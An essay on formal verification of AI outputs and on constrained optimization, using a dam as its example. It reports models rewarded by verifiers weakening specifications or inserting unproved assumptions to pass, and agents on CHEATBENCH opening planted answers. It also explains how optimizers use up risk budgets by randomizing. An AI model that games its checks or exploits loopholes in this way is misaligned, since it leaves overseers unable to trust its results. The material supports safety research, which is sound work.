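Experts can miss a weak postcondition even when they are looking for one. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing requires the common elements to be in the result. Requiring an element to be in the result "if and only if" it appears in both lists, rather than "only if", fixes this.

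An automated test found the flaw using only examples of correct behaviour, with no need for a program. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. A specification that rejects this result is *unsound* in Lahiri's sense, because it excludes correct behaviour. The test then changes the result, for instance by deleting an element, and checks whether the specification rejects the altered result. The more wrong results a specification accepts, the less *complete* it is. Across the whole set of specifications, the test found three that the reviewers had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors.

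The method requires someone to supply examples, and it depends on those examples being right and on the altered results resembling mistakes that programs actually make. Lahiri stresses that only the user knows what the user meant, and describes a tool, TiCoder, that generates test cases on which candidate programs give different results and has the user accept or reject them. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder.

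Weak conditions also get into the data that researchers use to train and test new systems. *ExVerus* (2026), a paper on repairing proofs for the Rust verifier Verus, drew on a collection of tasks translated from Dafny and found that many had preconditions and postconditions that were true by definition, which made the programs trivial to verify. A language model judged each task five times, and the 67 tasks that passed a majority vote were kept. The search in this case was probably the translation process, which would have favoured versions that verified.

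### Programs that change the question

A model rewarded for passing a verifier can also raise its reward by changing what the verifier has to prove. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to do this. The model can weaken the postcondition until it is trivially true, strengthen the precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. Earlier researchers had found weakened specifications in practice when they let models write their own.

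Their defence is an audit that outranks the verifier. It extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires an exact match with the original, then searches for any command that makes the verifier accept a claim without proving it. The scores make both kinds of cheating unprofitable:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully verified, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
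| Verified after altering the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Contains a claim accepted without proof | −2 or lower |

Partial proofs earn credit for each obligation they discharge. This could have created another loophole, because a model could give itself many easy things to prove, such as a loop condition that is just "true". Ma and colleagues therefore fix the list of obligations before the model starts. With this reward, the share of held-out tasks for which a 35-billion-parameter model wrote a verified program rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent on one Dafny benchmark.

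The paper doesn't give a rate of attempted cheating, so it is better evidence for the defence than for how often models attempt to cheat. Its audit also protects only the specification the model was given, so the cowbell program would still pass.

One of their experiments shows that a valid proof does not guarantee working software. The model had to repair a fault in a real Python project and also write a verified program that captured the required behaviour. After training, 88.1 per cent of the verified programs passed in the best evaluation, but at most 72.5 per cent of the repairs passed the project's own hidden tests. The verifier examined only the separate program modelling the repair, not the repair itself. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that verification and runtime tests measure different things.

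### Auditing the statement apart from the proof

Mathematicians faced the same problem in autumn 2026, when AI systems produced formal proofs far too long for anyone to read. The proofs were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check reliably shows that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but a reader may mistake that statement for a different theorem.

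*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a demonstration by the pseudonymous author Sonny, contains small Lean files that appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and that 1 is prime. Two rely on extra axioms or placeholders, which a standard command for listing a proof's axioms exposes. Another skips the final check and fails when a separate checker replays the proof. Three others change the meaning of the symbols or definitions, and every automated check accepts them. Only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will notice the change. A human built these examples on purpose, so they show that such proofs are possible, not how often they occur.

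Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains how to audit a Lean-checked proof. It begins with a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is harmless because Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement, but errors that make a statement easier to prove than the real theorem are dangerous.

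The Lean community used the post's four questions to check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released on 20 November. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gave these answers:

| Question | How the community answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the real conjecture? | The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it there |
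| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it |

The third step separates the statement from everything the AI wrote. Volunteers put the Riemann hypothesis in a small file that imports only Mathlib, and the tools then matched it against the theorem in Alpöge's library. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) added a check on Mathlib itself. All 8,322 of its compiled files matched the official versions byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition there. The main theorems also used only Lean's three standard axioms.

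People could therefore trust a proof of 17 million lines after reading very little, because its statement was short and rested on definitions that experts had examined long before. Other theorems require more reading. The startup Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the Xena post, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and its author knew of nobody who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, such as a missing group, but weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

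Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers in October 2026. Xena counts 290 with Lean code, and in about 38 of these, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while the Lean file proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem. In December the company published six papers on spheres in four dimensions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample to a famous conjecture, which is enough to refute it, while the papers also say there are infinitely many.

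For a dam, most of the work would go into answering the first of the four questions, because the engineers would have to vet formal definitions of inflow, gates and flooding for that one project.

### Failures outside what was proved

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when some of them crash. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code to find the bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

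Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The study found none in the verified protocols, which are notoriously easy to get wrong in distributed systems. This is good evidence that verification works where people apply it. It also shows that the place to look for failures in a verified system is its boundary with unverified code.

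When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* how to break the protection without contradicting the proof.

The device installs the key when it receives the third message and replies with the fourth. An attacker who blocks the fourth message makes the access point send the third again. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter that it combines with the key to encrypt each packet. Packets sent after the reset reuse old combinations of key and counter, which can let the attacker decrypt them. The attacker never learns the key, so the secrecy theorem remains true.

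The proof did not model key installation, and its specification did not forbid using a counter value twice. Adding that prohibition alone would not have helped, because a model without key installation cannot represent the counter resetting. In both this case and Fonseca's study, people searched for the flaws. Vanhoef and Piessens were looking for a weakness in a protocol that had been in use for more than a decade, and they found one that many earlier readers of the standard had missed.

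### Cheating by current AI agents

None of these cases shows an AI agent deciding on its own to fake a formal proof. Breitner, who created one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, notes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models helped uncover a burst of bugs in Lean's checkers that year. But Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked.

On ordinary tasks, by contrast, cheating is common. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agents on difficult assignments in ten categories, including coding, protein design and board games, with an opportunity to cheat planted in most of them. For example, an agent asked to locate a photograph from visual clues could find a file containing the coordinates. Learning that the file existed did not count as cheating, but trying to read it did. Averaged over the ten categories, cheating scores ranged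 from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Sol at 71.9. One category measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion, so the averages are not purely the share of tasks on which an agent cheated.

In the mathematics category, the agents had to prove an open conjecture independently, but the workspace contained a link to somebody else's supposed proof. Every agent opened the link in at least 52 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 opened it in 62 per cent, although it never cheated in five other categories. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder to the instructions often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably stop it.

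The opportunities were planted, so the scores don't measure how often agents would do this in everyday use. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score means only that an agent passed up these opportunities. Copying a proof is also different from getting a verifier to accept a worthless one. Even so, given these scores, it is unsafe to assume that an agent will leave a loophole alone because its users would obviously object.

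## Why constrained optimizers settle at the edge of the safe set

An optimizer can push a system into an unsafe state without exploiting any loophole. Actions that raise the objective often also move the system closer to a safety limit. For example, a fuller reservoir earns more money but is closer to its maximum safe water level. The best permitted option is then exactly at the limit, where a small error in the world model can put the real system past it.

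### Corners of a linear problem

The effect is easiest to see in a *linear program*, an optimization problem whose objective and limits are all weighted sums of the decisions. Suppose the dam's AI chooses only how much water to release each morning, *m*, and each evening, *e*, in millions of cubic metres. Each million earns £14,000 in the morning and £8,000 in the evening. The dam has 10 million to release, so *m* + *e* ≤ 10. A flood limit also requires 2*m* + *e* ≤ 16. Morning water counts double because it reaches the town when the river is already high.

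The permitted options form a four-sided region with these corners:

| Morning *m* | Evening *e* | Daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | £0 |
| 0 | 10 | £80,000 |
| 8 | 0 | £112,000 |
| 6 | 4 | £116,000 |

No point inside the region is the best, because releasing slightly more water would earn more. From a point on one of the sides, the AI can move along that side in at least one direction without losing revenue until it reaches a corner. So some corner is always among the best options, and here it is the corner where the dam uses all its water and the river is at the flood limit.

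If there are *n* decisions, at least *n* limits have no slack at a corner. A 30-day schedule that sets one turbine flow and one gate opening every hour contains 1,440 decisions, so at least 1,440 limits have no slack. Most of them would be harmless, such as the limit that a gate can't be more than fully shut, but the flood limit can easily be among them.

### Multipliers and slack

Real revenue curves bend, so the best option need not be a corner. The general tool for smooth problems is a set of rules called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which Boyd and Vandenberghe set out in *Convex Optimization*. Write each limit as *gᵢ*(*a*) ≤ 0, so that a negative value means there is room to spare. Under some technical assumptions, each limit has a number *λᵢ*, its *multiplier*, such that the best option *a** satisfies all of the following:

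1. *gᵢ*(*a**) ≤ 0
2. *λᵢ* ≥ 0
3. *λᵢ* *gᵢ*(*a**) = 0
4. ∇*U*(*a**) = Σ *λᵢ* ∇*gᵢ*(*a**)

The gradient, ∇, points in the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Condition 3, *complementary slackness*, means that a limit with room to spare must have a multiplier of zero. If every limit has room to spare, all the multipliers are zero and condition 4 reduces to ∇*U*(*a**) = 0. An option well inside the safe set can therefore be best only if the objective is flat there, usually because it peaks there.

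The multiplier also measures how much the best score would rise if the limit were one unit looser. Raising the flood limit in the example from 16 to 17 moves the best corner to *m* = 7 and *e* = 3, which earns £122,000, so the flood limit has a multiplier of £6,000. An extra million cubic metres of water would add only £2,000. Solvers usually report multipliers with the solution. A limit with a positive multiplier has no slack to absorb an error, so engineers can use the multipliers to decide which parts of the model to check first.

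Learned controllers show the same pattern. *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism* (2025) describes a controller that learns to steer a simulated system around a circular obstacle. Its estimated multiplier contributes significantly to changing the control when the system is near the obstacle.

### When the best option is inside

Suppose the dam's revenue peaks with the reservoir at 97 metres, because a fuller reservoir would spill rainwater that the turbines could have used. A safety limit of 100 metres then has a multiplier of zero. Lowering the limit to 99 metres would not reduce revenue, and a model error of half a metre would still leave the reservoir within the limit.

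The optimizer may also stop short of the safety limit because another limit, such as turbine capacity, stops it first, or because the gates have only a few positions and none brings the reservoir exactly to the safety limit. A weak search can also leave a safety margin by accident, but that margin is likely to shrink as training methods improve. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), a learned policy controls a braking vehicle that must not hit an obstacle. The policy nearly matches the calculated optimum near the boundary where the vehicle can only just stop, and deviates modestly from it nearer the centre of the feasible region.

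### Holding the reservoir at 100 metres

Suppose instead that revenue always rises with the water level, and that the specification requires the reservoir to stay at or below 100 metres above sea level. (The dam's original specification limits a probability, which an optimizer can use up in other ways.) The revenue-maximizing schedule holds the modelled level at exactly 100 metres. If the true level differs from the modelled one by a normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the true level exceeds the limit half the time.

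A more accurate model does not change that fraction. If the standard deviation fell to 5 centimetres, the reservoir would still be too high half the time, though by less. To make this happen less often, the engineers need a *margin*, a gap between the limit the verifier enforces and the one that matters.

The KKT multiplier gives the revenue lost for each metre of safety margin. When the water level is at 100 metres, the water falls 50 metres to the turbines and the dam earns about £3.5 million a month. Each metre of height lost costs 2 per cent of that, or £70,000 a month.

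| Margin | In standard deviations | Chance of exceeding 100 m | Monthly revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | £0 |
| 0.50 m | 1 | 16% | £35,000 |
| 0.82 m | 1.645 | 5% | £58,000 |
| 1.16 m | 2.326 | 1% | £81,000 |
| 1.55 m | 3.09 | 0.1% | £108,000 |

Accepting a 5 per cent risk is a common convention, but the right margin depends on how much damage exceeding the limit would do. If the damage would be £10 million, a 5 per cent monthly chance means an expected loss of £500,000. Widening the margin from 0.82 to 1.55 metres would cost about another £50,000 in revenue and cut the expected loss to £10,000.

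These figures also depend on the error being normally distributed. For a symmetric error of unknown shape, the engineers would need 3.16 standard deviations, or 1.58 metres, to be sure of a risk below 5 per cent. If they couldn't even assume symmetry, they would need 4.36 standard deviations, or 2.18 metres, by Cantelli's inequality.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trains AI policies against a limit based on Cantelli's inequality, with a target violation probability of 2 per cent. In two of three simulated tasks, all 60 training runs settled slightly beyond this limit. Even so, 82 of the 90 runs across all three tasks kept the actual violation probability below the target. In the two tasks where every run crossed the limit, the optimizer left no slack, so the remaining safety margin came entirely from the inequality's tendency to overestimate the violation probability.

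### The optimizer's curse

So far the error has been the same whichever schedule the AI picks. In practice a model is more accurate about some schedules than others, and selection can make the error worse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. The highest estimate is probably the highest partly because its error happened to be favourable.

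In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, all the options are equally good and each estimate has an independent error. The expected disappointment is then 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but less than the paper originally reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the 2007 correction raised it from 0.22 to 0.54.

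*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces these results and gives a short proof. The picked option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The estimate for the truly best option is right on average, and that option is worth at least as much as the one picked. On average, therefore, the picked option's estimate cannot be lower than its real value. In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the decision maker combines each estimate with a prior judgement of how valuable such options usually are, which pulls extreme estimates toward that prior. Ben-Haim objects that it is often unclear where the prior should come from.

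A similar effect applies to safety limits if more dangerous options tend to perform better. A dangerous option can pass verification only if the model underestimates its danger. The optimizer picks the best-performing option that passed, so it is likely to pick one whose danger the model underestimated.

Suppose the AI compares *n* schedules whose true peak levels are spread evenly between 95 and 105 metres. The model's estimate of each peak has an independent error, again with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the verifier passes a schedule if the estimate is at most 100 metres. The AI has learned to predict revenue from past earnings, which depend on the real water level, so it picks the schedule with the highest true peak among those that passed. About half the schedules pass, and only 4 per cent of these have true peaks above 100 metres.

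If the verifier also requires a margin of *d* metres, the chance that a given schedule both passes and exceeds 100 metres is *p* = 0.05 × [φ(*z*) − *z*(1 − Φ(*z*))], where *z* = *d*/0.5 and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The AI picks an unsafe schedule if at least one of the *n* schedules does both, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Schedules compared | Chance of an unsafe pick, no margin | Chance with a 0.82 m margin | Margin that keeps the chance at 5% |
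|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% | 0.45 m |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 0.96 m |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 65% | 1.36 m |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.68 m |

A margin that looks ample for a random schedule fails once the AI searches enough schedules. The calculation depends on two assumptions. First, the AI's revenue predictions must track the real level better than the verifier's model does. If the AI ranked schedules by the verifier's own estimates, the chance of an unsafe pick without a margin would be about 15 per cent with ten schedules and 42 per cent with a hundred, and would never exceed half. Second, the errors must differ between schedules. If they all came from one gauge, searching more schedules would give the AI no additional errors to exploit, although the reservoir would still be too high whenever that gauge read low.

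### Evidence from learned constraints

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in three engineering simulations. Two were of chemical plants that had to produce a minimum output, and the third was of Hanoi's water network, which had to keep a minimum pressure at every junction. In each, an optimizer minimized cost subject to a limit that a machine-learning model had estimated from data.

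They added a margin by *split conformal prediction*, a standard method that checks the model's errors on held-out data and sets a margin large enough to cover a chosen share of them, here 90 per cent. On random inputs the margin worked as promised, covering between 89 and 94 per cent. But it barely affected the optimizer's decisions:

| Simulation | Decisions that broke the real limit, no margin | With the 90% margin |
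|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In a second experiment on the two chemical plants, the margin covered as few as 17 per cent of the optimizer's decisions. Thind and colleagues also tested random points just as close to the edge. The margin covered these better in almost every run, so being near the edge explains only part of the failure. The rest occurs because the optimizer selects particular points along the edge. When a penalty pulled the optimizer towards a safe point in the interior, coverage returned to 100 per cent in 28 of 30 runs.

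Setting a stricter margin, by raising the target from 90 to 99 per cent, protected the decisions made with one kind of learned model but made their objective values 20 to 26 per cent worse. With the other kind, a neural network, coverage still fell short.

Their alternative is to test the optimizer's own decisions. They run the optimizer on 300 new objectives, check each decision against the real limit, and accept a margin only if at most 19 decisions fail. This supports a statistical guarantee that the failure rate is at most 12 per cent. In follow-up tests, none of the 22 accepted margins had a failure rate above 5 per cent, while the eight rejected ones failed 13 to 20 per cent of the time. The method requires checking hundreds of real outcomes, which is possible with a simulator but not with floods. The guarantee also covers only the optimizer they tested, on objectives of the same kind.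 A dam operator who later installed a stronger optimizer would have to repeat the tests.

### Errors on the safe side

The preceding argument applies to models that are sometimes too optimistic. If the verifier's estimate of the peak level is never below the true one, every schedule that passes stays at or below 100 metres, and searching ten thousand schedules is as safe in this respect as searching ten. The search will tend to select schedules for which the estimate is least pessimistic, but these are also within the limit, so the reservoir can safely sit at the verified edge.

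This is why Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a conservative overapproximation and not just an accurate model. Their most ambitious version is a world model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Physical theories are reliable only within certain domains, so they add that the specification must keep the system where the theory is known to be accurate. An optimizer may end up at the edge of that domain as well, so the engineers need to draw its boundary cautiously too.

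### Engineering replies

Engineers dealt with optimizers that settle at the edge long before anyone proposed verifying advanced AI. In *robust optimization*, they list the values that each uncertain quantity might take and require the solution to meet its limits for all of them. Suppose 100 streams feed the reservoir, and each could raise it by up to 2 centimetres more than forecast. Full protection needs a margin of 2 metres, which costs the dam £140,000 a month. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called such a loss the "price of robustness" and proposed reducing it by letting engineers choose how many quantities can take their worst values at once. If the streams' errors are independent and symmetric, guarding against about 24 of them keeps the risk of exceeding the limit near 1 per cent, with a margin of half a metre and a monthly cost of £34,000. But when one storm swells every stream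 in the valley, the errors are not independent and the half-metre margin is too small.

*Tightened constraints* require the planner to stay a fixed margin inside the real limit, and a proof shows that the real system never strays from the plan by more than that margin. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses this argument for a controller that is still learning how its system moves. Every model that remains plausible predicts a path within that margin of the planned one, so the real system stays safe whichever model is right.

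*Control barrier functions* limit how quickly a system may approach the edge. Let *h* be the distance to the limit, here 100 metres minus the water level. The controller must keep the rate of change of *h* at or above −*αh* for some constant *α*. With *α* at 0.1 per hour, the water may rise by 20 centimetres an hour at 98 metres but by only 5 at 99.5. This prevents fast-rising water from overshooting the limit, but a controller that maximizes revenue still approaches it over time. After a day at the fastest permitted rate, water that started at 98 metres would be at 99.8. A barrier function therefore also needs a margin if the model of the water level may be wrong. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) applies a similar idea to training, with settings that affect how fast the constraint values of successive policies may approach the boundary.

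A margin can also change during use. The method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) hands control to a backup policy sooner when it infers that safety is declining. It guarantees a limit on a long-run average error rate, but not that the backup policy is safe.

### Whether a margin only moves the edge

With a margin of 0.82 metres, the AI holds the modelled level at 99.18 metres, as close to the new limit as it was to the old one. The margin still helps, because flooding depends on the physical level, and the model's error now has to be larger to cause a flood. If the engineers know that the error never exceeds 1 metre, a 1-metre margin prevents every violation, however many schedules the AI compares.

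Without a known bound, the margin has to grow with the number of schedules searched. For the normally distributed errors in the earlier calculation, it grows slowly, from 0.45 metres for ten schedules to 1.68 metres for ten thousand. If extreme errors were more common, the margin would have to be larger. The engineers would also have to estimate the errors for schedules like those the optimizer will pick, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that aggressive optimization moves away from the regions where estimates are reliable.

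The effect of a model error also depends on which part of the model is wrong. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) compares two kinds of error in a planner that steers around an obstacle inside a square workspace. Inaccurate estimates of its distance from the limits made the planner too cautious. When it had exact distances but a badly wrong model of its own speed, it reached the goal but broke limits in three of five runs. An engineer who had tested only the distance estimates would have set the margin too small.

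Saligrama (2026) proves in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* that a controller cannot always replace a permanent margin by collecting data until the error is small, because it may be able to learn what it needs only by taking the risk it is trying to assess. In one example, a device is either healthy or worn. Running it harder earns more and reveals more about its condition, but uses up a limited heat allowance if it is worn. A controller that must be safe in both cases can collect only a fixed amount of evidence before it has to act as though the device is healthy. The evidence needed for a very low error rate grows with the length of the task, so on a long enough task the controller never collects enough and keeps earning less than it could if the device were known to be healthy.

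The dam's operators would face this problem if the only way to learn how the embankment behaves at 100 metres were to fill the reservoir to that level. Saligrama also gives a case where learning works. A vehicle with unknown brakes can safely test how good they are by braking as hard as possible, and can repeat the test until the data justify a smaller margin.

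## How optimizers spend the whole of a permitted risk budget

Many safety specifications limit a probability instead of a physical quantity such as the water level, and an optimizer can run up to that kind of limit too. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) gives a sample. In slightly simplified notation, it requires:

P( for some person *v*: Harmed(*v*) in *M*(AI, ω), and not Harmed(*v*) in *M*(nothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

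Here ω specifies how everything uncertain turns out, including every storm and sensor fault. *M*(AI, ω) is the course of events that the world model predicts with the AI in control, and *M*(nothing, ω) is the course it predicts under the same ω if the AI does nothing. The specification's writers have to define Harmed, a yes-or-no property. The formula limits the probability that the AI harms at least one person who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Ammann kept a bound relative to doing nothing as an example in the 2026 thesis.

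Because the AI is compared with inaction, a storm that would have flooded the town anyway doesn't count against it. The comparison also exempts some harm that the AI does cause. If the storm alone would have put 10 centimetres of water in a kitchen, the kitchen's owner counts as harmed either way, so a schedule that raises the water to two metres adds nothing to the probability of harm. Someone also has to decide what counts as inaction for a dam, since leaving the gates where they are can itself be dangerous.

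### Chance constraints and constrained decision processes

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of breaking a rule. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, require that all the conditions in a group hold together with probability at least 1 − Δ, where Δ is the risk budget. In their main example, a passenger in a small automated aircraft accepts a 1 per cent chance that the itinerary fails, but only a 0.0001 per cent chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

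Researchers who train AI controllers more often use a *constrained Markov decision process*. In each state, the controller picks an action, which brings a reward and a cost and leads to the next state. The controller must maximize the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit *d*. Ono and colleagues object that this limits only an average. With *d* at 25, a policy may incur a cost of 25 on every run, or no cost on 39 runs and a cost of 1,000 on the fortieth. If the designers set the cost of a run to 1 when it contains any violation and to 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of a violation, so the two kinds of limit are the same.

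### Why no budget is left over

Suppose a safe policy earns 10 with no risk, and a reckless policy earns 11 with a risk of 10⁻². The reckless policy exceeds a limit of 10⁻⁴ a hundredfold. But a controller can draw lots before each run and use the reckless policy 1 per cent of the time. Its overall risk is then 0.01 × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, which meets the bound exactly, and it earns 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 11 = 10.01. (ARIA's formula asks for strictly less than 10⁻⁴, so the share would have to stay just under 1 per cent.)

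The same method improves any policy that leaves part of the budget unused, as long as some riskier policy has a higher expected reward. Mixing in a little of the riskier policy raises the expected reward and stays within the limit. The best policy therefore uses the whole budget, unless its expected reward is already as high as the controller could achieve with no limit. This is true even when the gain is small, as in the example, where using the entire budget raises the reward by 0.1 per cent.

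This illustrates a general theorem that the best policy in a constrained decision process may have to randomize. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a version by Feinberg and Rothblum for processes that eventually end. With *W* constraints, the controller can reach the optimum by choosing at random, once at the start, among *W* + 1 deterministic policies, each of which differs from the next in exactly one state. With one constraint, there are two policies, as in the example.

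The random draw helps the controller pursue its objective by letting it take exactly as much risk as the limit allows. It is not a safeguard, and on runs when it selects the reckless policy, people face a risk of 1 in 100.

Designers could forbid randomization, which in this example would leave only the safe policy. That won't always help, because the AI can sometimes use randomness in its environment instead. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that optimal policies without randomization exist for a class of problems in which the next state is drawn from a continuous distribution. Roughly speaking, the dam's AI could run the reckless schedule whenever the last two digits of a precise rainfall reading are 37.

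A better fix is to apply the limit throughout the run as well as at the start. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) requires a policy to stay within its limits after every history it can reach. A permitted mixture then cannot include a policy that would break the limits on its own, and at least one optimal policy is deterministic. The controller in the example could then get no more than 10.

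### Putting the risk where it pays

If a third policy earned 10.5 with a risk of 10⁻³, the controller could use it a tenth of the time and earn 10.05, five times the gain for the same risk budget. Optimizers also look for the most gain per unit of risk within a single plan, a technique Ono and Williams named *risk allocation* in 2008. It relies on Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The plan therefore complies if the risk of violating each condition *i* stays within its own allowance δᵢ and the allowances add up to no more than Δ. Within that limit, the planner chooses the allowances that give the best performance.

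Ono and colleagues explain the idea with a racing car that must keep its chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 per cent. A good driver passes close to the wall at the corner, where doing so shortens the route, and keeps well away from it on the straight, where going closer would save no time.

*Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) describes the usual algorithm, which starts with any workable split of the risk budget among the conditions and finds the best plan for that split. It then checks which conditions limit the plan, shifts risk to them from the others, and repeats until performance stops improving. In a simulation in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), the planned path ran close to two of four boundaries, and the optimized split allowed more risk at those two. The actual risk then closely matched the allowances over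 the whole journey, so the plan left little of its risk budget unused.

Suppose the dam's flood budget is 1 in 1,000 over 30 days, and the error in each day's predicted peak level is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a metre. A metre of safety margin costs £1,000 in revenue on an ordinary day, but £10,000 on each of three days when a heatwave raises electricity prices.

| | Equal split | Most profitable split |
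|---|---|---|
| Risk on each ordinary day | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 61,000 |
| Risk on each heatwave day | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 5,400 |
| Margin on an ordinary day | 1.99 m | 2.08 m |
| Margin on a heatwave day | 1.99 m | 1.78 m |
| Revenue lost to margins over the month | £113,700 | £109,500 |

The most profitable split earns another £4,200 and puts 56 per cent of the month's risk on three days. The total risk for the month is still 1 in 1,000, so the certificate is the same. If families camp by the river in hot weather, the risk is now highest when the most people are there.

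### Severity, correlation and who bears the risk

ARIA's formula counts a future in which the AI harms one person the same as one in which it harms ten thousand. Once the AI has caused one house to flood, the specification gives it no reason to avoid flooding the rest of the street, and continuing to generate electricity may be the most profitable option.

The formula can favour disasters that strike everyone together. Suppose ten villages lie below the dam and each has a 10⁻⁴ chance of flooding. If they flood independently, the chance that at least one floods is about 10⁻³, ten times the limit. If they always flood together, the chance is 10⁻⁴. The average number of flooded villages is the same in both cases, but even a verifier that computes the probability exactly will rate the schedule under which all ten flood together as ten times safer.

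A verifier that uses Boole's inequality adds up the ten risks either way, so it doesn't have this bias. Ono and colleagues consider this a weakness of their method, because if *N* violations always coincide, the true risk is only 1/*N* of the budget. But the cruder calculation seems preferable when the aim is to avoid losing ten villages in one night.

The bound also doesn't specify who is at risk. A schedule can put the same street in danger every month because the formula refers only to "someone". A separate limit for each resident would prevent that, but it would allow a small chance of flooding everyone at once.

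Designers can limit the amount of harm instead. One way is to cap *expected harm*, the average over all outcomes. Another is to cap *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The table compares three schedules:

| | A: one street | B: whole town | C: whole town, very rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
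| Damage if it happens | £1 million | £500 million | £500 million |
| Expected harm | £1,000 | £500,000 | £1,000 |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 100 | £100,000 | £50 million | £100,000 |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 100,000 | £1 million | £500 million | £100 million |

A probability limit of 1 in 1,000 permits all three. A limit of £2,000 on expected harm rules out B but does not distinguish A from C, so the optimizer may trade frequent small floods for a rare catastrophe. CVaR over the worst 1 in 100 outcomes does not distinguish them either, because when harm is rarer than the chosen fraction, CVaR is the expected harm divided by that fraction. CVaR distinguishes A from C only over a much narrower tail, and engineers have little data on events that rare.

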